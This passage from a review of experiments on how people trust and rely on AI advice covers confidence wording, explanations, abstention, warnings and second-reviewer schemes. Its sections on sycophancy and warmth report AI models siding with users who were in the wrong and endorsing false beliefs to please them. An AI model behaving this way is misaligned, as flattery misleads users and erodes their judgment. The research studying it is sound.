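Studies of other AI systems have also found gaps between stated trust and reliance. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust in an AI, they don't reliably depend on it less. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Participants' trust ratings fell further than their reliance. In another of the six, describing a decision as risky affected stated trust in AI more than it affected behaviour.

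That is little evidence for a general rule, especially as trust ratings and reliance aren't measured on a common scale. A person may also reasonably keep following a system she trusts less because it is still more accurate than she is.

People's reports of their own reliance can differ from their behaviour as much as their reports of trust do. In the face experiment, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 62% of faces, while those who said they had not used it agreed with it on 54%. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they depend too much on an AI will learn little from their answers unless it also gives them some wrong recommendations and counts how many they accept.

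## How an AI's way of answering changes trust

People who follow an AI they distrust may be responding to the particular answer rather than to their general opinion of the system. Two answers that recommend the same thing can differ in how sure they sound, how long they are and how much they flatter the reader. Developers can change these features without making the system more accurate.

A feature of an answer helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it is more common in right answers. Suppose 90% of an AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong answers sound confident. If confident wording persuades people, they will accept more advice, but they won't get better at choosing which to accept. If instead only 40% of the wrong answers sound confident, someone who accepts only the confident answers has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, well above Anna's and Ben's, even if she knows nothing about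 the subject.

### How sure an answer sounds

People who can't check a human advisor's accuracy tend to go by how confident he seems. They can do the same with a chatbot, but its wording may leave out information available from the language model behind it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can sometimes read off the probability it gave to each option, but users normally see only the text.

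*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these internal probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

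The table shows how well the internal probabilities and the people separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the questions the model got right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's internal probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
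| AUC of people who read the explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows normal curves of equal width, the internal probabilities correspond to a d′ of about 1, which is as good as Anna's or Ben's. People's estimates correspond to only 0.3 or 0.4. So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their errors, but very little of it reached the reader.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and people used to a chatbot's performance on ordinary questions would have expected it to do better.

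In the second experiment, 179 people read responses that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some responses gave only this phrase and the answer, in about nine words, while others added a short or long explanation. The researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with the length of the response. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC of 0.54) than with the nine-word responses (0.57). Length may therefore explain part of the chatbot's advantage over human advisors in the conversations about trivia and science, where its messages were about four times as long.

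Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the ordinary explanations. The result is encouraging, but no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop reading it after seeing the same phrases many times.

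The matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Wording that signals doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a colleague.

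Prompting a model to sound less sure can also make it give bad reasons for doubting a correct answer. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers had it write a hesitant explanation, it said the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### What people look for in an explanation

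Numerical confidence scores can be hard to compare between AI systems, even though they seem more precise than phrases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament with 16 AI systems built by different entrants. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

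When teams relied on the scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time, though they did this too seldom for the figure to be precise. Scores help in choosing between two systems only if both use the same scale, and one developer's 90% may mean the same as another's 70%.

Explanations could work better because they let people examine the reasoning. To find out whether players judged explanations by the right features, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. They then calculated how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team chose that answer.

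The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The teams' choices were better predicted by the presence of quotations (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and shared words (63%). The only leading predictor of both was whether the explanation relied on specific evidence, such as a clue in the question.

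These percentages should be compared with 59%, because the AI's answers were right 59% of the time and someone who assumed that every answer was right would match that figure. The explanations were rated for understanding and coherence by a language model, which may have recognised some of the right answers and rated their explanations more highly for that reason. If so, these qualities would be less informative to a person who doesn't know the answer.

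It is also uncertain how much the explanations influenced the players. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they revised their answers. Teams relied on agreement between the AI systems in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35%, and an explanation in only 4%. Players who recognise a right answer will choose it whatever the explanation looks like, so if right answers also tend to come with quotations, quotations will predict the choice without having caused it. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their observations can't establish causes.

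Still, in some cases an explanation clearly mattered. One team's answer matched the one a system gave with 95% confidence, while a second system gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said they trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the question itself. The team switched to the second system's answer and was right. Readers can check a quotation from the question in seconds, unlike a general claim about chemistry or history. But a system can quote a clue accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

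### When the AI sometimes declines to advise

An AI system could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions overall, but on only 10 of the hardest 20. If it declines to answer those 20, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5%. The advice it still gives then deserves more trust than before, but users may not trust it more.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI that can abstain from answering. In their experiment, 455 people each made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose or how to pay off a debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could change their choice. They never found out whether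 they or the AI had been right.

One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice during decisions three to six they saw "No advice available." The last two decisions were the same for everyone. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

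| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| The other 340 | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The two groups' responses to the AI's silence differed significantly, but the drop among the less confident participants was not significant by itself. Participants' responses depended on how skilled they thought they were, while their actual accuracy before seeing the advice made no detectable difference.

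Among self-rated experts, the AI's silences seem to have prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first choice was poor, experts whose AI always gave advice switched 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes declined to advise switched 61% of the time before it first declined and 67% afterwards. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

The researchers think that experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, and that an occasional silence gives them a rest. Experts whose AI sometimes declined to give advice did report less mental effort. However, in the researchers' analysis, this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, while the total difference was about 15. They also report that the silences had almost no effect on acceptance other than through reduced effort. But their model estimated a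 single such effect for all participants, so an increase among experts and a decrease among the rest could have cancelled out.

Another possible explanation is that confident people began to ignore the AI that always advised because some of its advice seemed pointless. In its two extra pieces of advice, it recommended a different good option even when the participant had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether experts who had met more disagreement switched less at the end. They found no sign of this, but there were so few experts that the check could easily have missed an effect.

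The silences did not detectably raise experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. Acceptance therefore changed without a measurable change in trust, much as it did among the Greek teachers.

All the advice in this experiment was good, so the experiment can't show whether people who accept more advice from a selective system also accept more of its errors. They might, because a system that sometimes declines to answer gives the impression that it has checked the answers it does give. That impression would be justified if the system reliably declined the hardest questions, but not if it declined at random, as the researchers had it do here.

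### Advisors that share the user's values

In the London experiment on risk, people relied more on a human advisor who shared their values, even though those values had nothing to do with the estimates. On personal questions, values are relevant to the advice. A chatbot advising someone on whether to take a promotion can match her values by recommending what they favour or by giving reasons she cares about.

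In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other. One was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the three AI advisors replied as follows.

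| What matched the person's values | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reason only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often chose the one that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision, and its lead over each of the others was significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to offer an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about.

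The preference is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three advisors recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, and they split the choices for that decision. Together they received 60% of all choices, a majority but less than the 67% expected by chance. The two advisors with matching reasons received 71%, slightly more than chance. Participants also never said what they would do. The researchers inferred their preferred decision from the questionnaire, but a person who values friendship may still want to stay home and prepare.

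The lead disappeared when participants next considered using the advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They declined every advisor in 12% of cases when the AI would only advise them, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. People whose values were more one-sided were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

Park and colleagues measured which advisor people would consult, not whether anyone took the advice. Their results are therefore closer to the finding that people choose human advisors who are positive towards them.

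### Agreement and flattery

An AI's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the AI is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an AI is right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently of hers. If they agree, the chance that she is right rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. If the AI instead repeats her answer half the time and gives its own the other half, their agreement raises the chance only to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.18), or about 78%.

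| | Honest AI | AI that repeats her answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she is right if it agrees | 90% | 78% |
| Chance she is right if it disagrees | 37% | 37% |
| Share of her errors that it challenges | 80% | 40% |

The chatbot's agreement is now much less informative, but its disagreement is as informative as before, because it never disagrees just to please her. A user who knows that a chatbot tends to flatter should therefore discount its praise but still take its objections seriously, though she will hear half as many of them.

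An AI's agreement can do harm even when it isn't flattery. In the trivia tournament, when one of the two AI systems happened to give the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for AI systems that agree with users too readily or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied it in advice about personal conflicts. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, the forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

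The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one. Trust is on a 0 to 7 scale, and the other ratings are on a 1 to 7 scale.

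| | Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the advisor's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

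Approval raised both trust and acceptance, and participants were also more inclined to use the approving AI again. The second experiment suggests that the added trust was not what led people to accept the verdict. Participants trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for morals. This effect was slightly smaller than that of flattery in the same experiment for competence, and larger for morals. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. They may have accepted the verdict simply because it was pleasant to hear.

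The advisor's approval had more influence on participants who saw the advisor as more objective and, in the first experiment, on those with more favourable attitudes to AI. The finding about attitudes agrees with the evidence that people who think well of AI accept more of its errors, though here too the researchers only measured attitudes and did not manipulate them.

Approval was not compared with a neutral reply, and the older studies of trusted and distrusted sources have the same gap. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from people who gave in to harsh criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble creating a neutral reply because participants often read one as approval.

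In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the approving reply was bad advice by that standard. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous, so it is unclear which chatbot was right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The live experiment shows that an AI's verdict can change how people see their own quarrels, but not that the approving chatbot left them with a less accurate view.

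### A warm manner and what it does to accuracy

Flattery concerns what an answer says about the user, while warmth concerns its tone, so a friendly chatbot can still tell someone that she was wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, replies with the same content had either a casual, personal tone or a neutral one. The tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were or on how willing they were to make amends.

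Training a model to be warm can change the content of its answers as well as their tone. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, 2026). The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

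An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for making replies warmer. These were to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a close friend while keeping every factual detail the same. If the rewritten replies followed these instructions, the models became less accurate after learning from examples that were warmer but no less correct. One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits together.

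These results describe the models' answers and don't measure users' trust in the warm versions. Together with the experiment on tone, they suggest that warmth is dangerous mainly because it makes the advice worse, and less because it makes people accept bad advice. If so, users would need to trust a warm model less, though its friendly tone gives them no reason to.

### The case for a pleasant manner

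A pleasant AI system could still help people by making them more receptive to good advice, which they often give too little weight whether it comes from a human or a machine. In the trust-game experiments, an advisor's show of trust had this effect when he was well informed. In conversations where chatbots had been told which answer to defend, flattering ones also tended to be more persuasive, which is useful when that answer is right.

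Whether a friendlier manner helps depends on how sceptical a person already is. Suppose it makes Anna and Ben more willing to accept advice without changing how well they tell right advice from wrong. Anna now accepts 92% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, up from 90% and 60%. Ben accepts 79% and 40%, up from 70% and 30%. The table shows how many yes-or-no questions each gets right.

| | Neutral AI, right 90% of the time | Friendly AI, right 90% of the time | Friendly AI, right 80% of the time |
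|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85% | 86% | 81% |
| Ben | 70% | 77% | 75% |

Ben rejects a lot of good advice, so a friendlier manner helps him even if the AI becomes less accurate. Anna already accepts most of what she hears, so she gains almost nothing if accuracy stays the same and loses if it falls. Someone who seeks out a warm chatbot for company is probably more like Anna.

The direct evidence for this benefit is thin. The disapproving replies in the imagined conflicts were good advice by the forum's standard, and a friendly tone did not make participants significantly more willing to follow them. A friendly tone may have helped in a smaller way, since its effect on trust in the advisor's morals was 0.57 points more favourable for disapproving replies than for approving ones. Someone who has just heard unwelcome criticism might therefore be more willing to return to a friendly critic than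 to a cold one, though Cheng and colleagues found that tone had no significant effect on people's willingness to use the AI again.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules about how their models should answer. In early 2026, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both asked models to be honest about their uncertainty and not to flatter users. Anthropic's constitution also said that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways that don't serve their real interests.

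Wording that matches a model's internal confidence seems to help people judge its answers, but researchers have mostly inferred this from selected cases. There is stronger evidence that an AI's approval changes people's judgment, at least compared with its disapproval. The experiments provide little evidence about reliance because they lasted a single session. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the approving AI, but nobody checked whether they did.

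Users give developers less reason to keep the rule against flattery than any of the other rules. Participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and developers use ratings like these to train and compare models. Many participants described the approving AI as objective or honest. A developer who relied on such ratings could make a model more flattering while its users reported that it had become more trustworthy.

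## What helps people reject wrong advice and keep right advice

User ratings give developers little reason to make their models less flattering, so an organisation that relies on AI advice may have to protect its decisions itself. It can warn its reviewers about the AI's mistakes or tell them how accurate the AI is. It can also have reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, or bring in a second person when a reviewer disagrees with the advice.

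### A test for any remedy

A useful remedy has to improve discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and not merely lower acceptance.

Suppose that reviewers accept 90% of an AI's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. After their employer adds a warning, they accept 76% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen by almost half, but the reviewers are no better at telling which recommendations are wrong, since d′ was 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 before the warning and is 0.71 + 0.58 = 1.29 after it. The table shows what happens if the AI is right 95% of the time.

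| Share of all cases | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts wrong advice | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Reviewer rejects right advice | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| All mistakes | 12.0% | 24.2% |

The warning has doubled the number of mistakes. It causes about 12 wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance it prevents. The warning is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection.

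With these figures, the warning reduces total mistakes only if the AI is right less than 61% of the time. This is why suspicion could raise people's scores in the experiment on emissions figures, where four of the seven were wrong.

If a different measure cut acceptance of wrong advice to 28% and left acceptance of right advice at 90%, d′ would rise to 1.86. Mistakes would fall to 10.9% of cases with the AI that is right 95% of the time, and would also fall with a less accurate AI.

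### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants, who had no medical role, classified tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictional disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The AI was wrong on ten of them, all of the same type, with a 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

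In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or that 80% were correct, or they read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 new people, some of whom worked without the AI.

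The AI gave right advice on samples with the opposite 60–40 split, which were about as hard to judge. These samples are a fair comparison because almost nobody made mistakes on the easier ones. The d′ values in the table are approximate because they come from the group averages.

| Experiment | What participants read | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice on similar samples | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
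| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 |

In the first two experiments, the warnings led people to accept much less wrong advice and reject hardly any more right advice. This was possible because participants knew the rule for classifying the samples and could check every recommendation by looking. A warning that makes people look more carefully will help them tell right advice from wrong if looking is enough to reveal the error.

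In the third experiment, however, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Participants without the AI made errors on only 4% of the samples for which it gave the others wrong advice. So the AI led people to make many mistakes that they could easily have avoided, whether or not they had read the warning. In the second and third experiments combined, warned participants accepted about 24% of the wrong advice and unwarned participants about 32%. The warning probably helps somewhat in this task, but less than the second experiment alone suggests.

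Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages in the first experiment are consistent with this, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. Even the overall difference among the three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.068) when the analysis of the AI-assisted phase accounted for which colour meant disease.

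The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people would keep making the AI's mistakes after it was gone. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, participants who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 15% of those who had read the warning and 6% of those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute say the warning reduced this after-effect, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment leaves it uncertain whether the warning made the difference. In the second experiment, the gap between the two groups after the AI was gone was larger, at about 14% with the warning and 28% without it.

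### Instructions to stay sceptical

A warning might help more if it included instructions on what to do. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on an AI. They ran four small experiments with 131 people in total. In two, participants sorted geometric shapes into types using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated.

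All participants first classified 216 images alone. In a second session, they saw what they believed was an AI's answer to each one. These answers were right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. The three most accurate participants in the laboratory each earned an extra €40, and the best online participants also received a bonus.

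The two groups read similar information in different orders. One group read that the AI had done very well in tests but could make some errors, and that they should use its answers. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% |
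| Told only about the AI | 85.9% | 46.0% |

The instruction to be cautious changed neither discrimination (d′ was about 1.2 in both groups) nor acceptance by much. Peters and Scharlau also measured how much the advice improved people's classification of the images compared with each person's first session. Participants told to be cautious benefited slightly less from right advice, and the evidence that wrong advice harmed them less was inconclusive.

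The instruction may not have produced any distrust, so this result doesn't show that distrust is useless. The two groups' ratings of trust and distrust over the whole experiment did not reliably differ. Both groups had also read that the AI could make errors, so the experiment tested what a stronger reminder adds to a mild one, which was apparently very little.

Participants noticed when the AI's advice got worse. Their trust fell and did not fully recover when the advice improved, according to a summary by TRR 318, the research project behind the experiments. (The article's abstract reports that trust rose, but its results section matches the summary.) Yet participants classified images no better after this experience than before it.

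The ratings also fit the view that trust mostly affects how readily people accept advice. Participants who trusted the AI more gained more from its right answers (r = 0.38) and lost more from its wrong ones (r = −0.39). If that relationship is causal, lowering their trust would have reduced both the losses and the gains, as the warning does in the worked example.

The results may differ from those of the first two medical experiments because the tasks differed. The medical AI made one kind of mistake, which anyone could see by comparing the two colours. The Paderborn AI made mistakes at random, on images that many participants found hard to classify on their own, so being more careful would have done little to help them notice the mistakes.

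### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Unlike a general warning, an accuracy figure gives people a reason to trust one AI more than another. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues studied what happens when people learn how accurate an AI lie detector is. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying.

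In the main experiment, 545 people read five transcripts each and guessed which of three people was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. The AI was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now old, but the researchers controlled its accuracy by selecting transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants were told how many it got right before they made their final choices.

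| AI's accuracy | If participants did not know it | If participants knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | They did significantly worse than on their own | They avoided this loss |
| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | They did better than on their own | They did better by a similar amount |

Disclosing the AI's accuracy mattered most for the worst AI because people expected too much of it. When the AI was about as good as they expected, they relied on it to a similar extent whether or not they saw the accuracy figure. Seeing the figure therefore corrects a mistaken opinion of a system, much as ground-truth feedback does, but people don't have to experience the system's errors first.

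The figure was also unusually precise, since it showed participants how many of the AI's answers to these five questions were right. A real user would normally see an average from past tests, and her own cases might be harder or different. If a company tests a system on clear photographs and she uses it on blurred ones, a correctly reported accuracy figure can still make her trust the system too much.

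Like feedback, an accuracy figure helps people decide which AI to trust, but not which of its recommendations to reject. Information about individual cases could help with that. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case, then either showed people these estimates or used them to adapt how the AI gave its advice. People accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, and their final decisions improved. The method depends on good estimates for the person as well as the AI, and those may be hard to get for someone who has just started using a system.

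### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who sees an AI's answer first may never work out her own. Requiring her to commit to an answer before she sees the advice should make her think about the case and give her something to compare the advice with.

Early experiments supported having people give their own answer before they see the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, answering first reduced over-reliance more than showing people the advice immediately with an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI, but says that its effect on decisions in general is not entirely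 clear.

The radiology result doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because people who agree with an AI less often may be rejecting right advice too. The comparisons with explanations are hard to interpret because an explanation can make people accept more wrong advice, so answering first might look good only by comparison.

Spillner and colleagues separated the effects of the two features. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and use information such as grades, exams passed and unpaid fees to predict whether each of 15 real students had graduated or dropped out. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. In each group, about half saw an explanation that highlighted three facts about the student. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. Participants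 did not learn the right answers during the task.

Participants who answered first accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions, with or without explanations. In the statistical model, answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61% of them after answering first.

Overall agreement with the AI rose by much less, and that increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Spillner and colleagues don't report the effect on right predictions separately, but it was probably small. If so, answering first made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, not just more willing to accept advice. Only four of the predictions were wrong, so the size of this effect may depend on which students the AI happened to get wrong.

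It isn't clear why answering first would have this effect. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to another opinion. They may also have come to trust the AI because it often agreed with the answers they had just given, which is how people without feedback often judge human advisors. But answering first raised stated trust only among people who saw explanations or said they knew the subject, whereas over-reliance rose more generally.

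The judge-advisor system requires people to give their own answer before they see advice, so many of the experiments that measure reliance on AI use a procedure that may itself change reliance. Those experiments may overstate how much wrong advice people accept when they see the AI's answer straight away if Spillner and colleagues' result holds for other tasks, but they understate it if the earlier results hold.

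Another approach is to divide a task into steps and have people review the AI's work at each one, since smaller steps may be easier to check. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested this and found that the benefit depended on people making good decisions at the intermediate steps. The procedure did not significantly change their trust in the AI.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

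Someone who answers first and then sees the AI's answer has to judge a dispute in which she is one of the parties. The hybrid confirmation tree gives this decision to someone else. It works as follows:

1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

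With a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person only has to work when the first two votes differ. Let p be the probability that a person is right and q the probability that the AI is. If their errors are independent,

accuracy of the tree = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases in which the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases in which the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right in 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of cases, more than either a person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree, and so need the second person, in 38% of cases.

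The tree relies on people's skill at the task, not their skill at judging advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets containing a total of 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They took the answers people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated what the tree would have decided.

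The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain came from the one-third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the person and the AI first disagreed | Share of all cases | Right after a person saw the advice | Right after a second person decided |
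|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also missed about two thirds of its useful corrections. The second person, who had no answer of their own to defend, sided with the AI much more often. Per 100 cases, the second person's choices add about eight right answers in the first row and lose about four in the second.

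Berger and colleagues explain the tree's advantage partly by people's poor discrimination between right and wrong advice, but these averages suggest that the second person discriminated hardly any better. People who saw the advice adopted 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.43. The second person sided with the AI on 71% of its right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.48. Most of the advantage in the pooled data therefore seems to come from accepting more of the AI's answers, which helps because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. These are averages over ten tasks, so discrimination may have improved more in some individual datasets.

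By the test at the start of this section, the tree mainly corrects under-reliance. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be the worse choice for any AI that is right less than about 53% of the time. It would also be an odd choice for an organisation that mainly fears letting the AI's errors through.

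### The cost of the second person

The share of cases that the second person had to judge ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews. An organisation would therefore need 122 to 149 human judgments for every 100 cases, instead of the 100 needed with ordinary advice. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this extra work. A stricter comparison would give the advised group a second reviewer for the same number of cases.

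The second person's accuracy also matters. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the first person came from the least accurate group, the tree did 17 points better than ordinary advice if the second person came from the most accurate group, but about one point worse if the second person also came from the least accurate group. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and reserve its senior doctors for the disagreements.

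The tree fails when people have little idea of the answer. In the hotel-review task, people working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. With those figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, far below that of accepting every AI answer, because the second person is little better than a coin toss. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with AI advice that came with an explanation, in 16 conditions. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all from the hotel-review task.

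None of the people who made these decisions were working within a tree. In a live version, the first person might take less care because she knows that the AI will also judge the case and a colleague may make the final decision. The second person would know that every case she receives is disputed, which could make her more careful or just slower. The calculations also don't show how reviewers would feel if a colleague overruled them.

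### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

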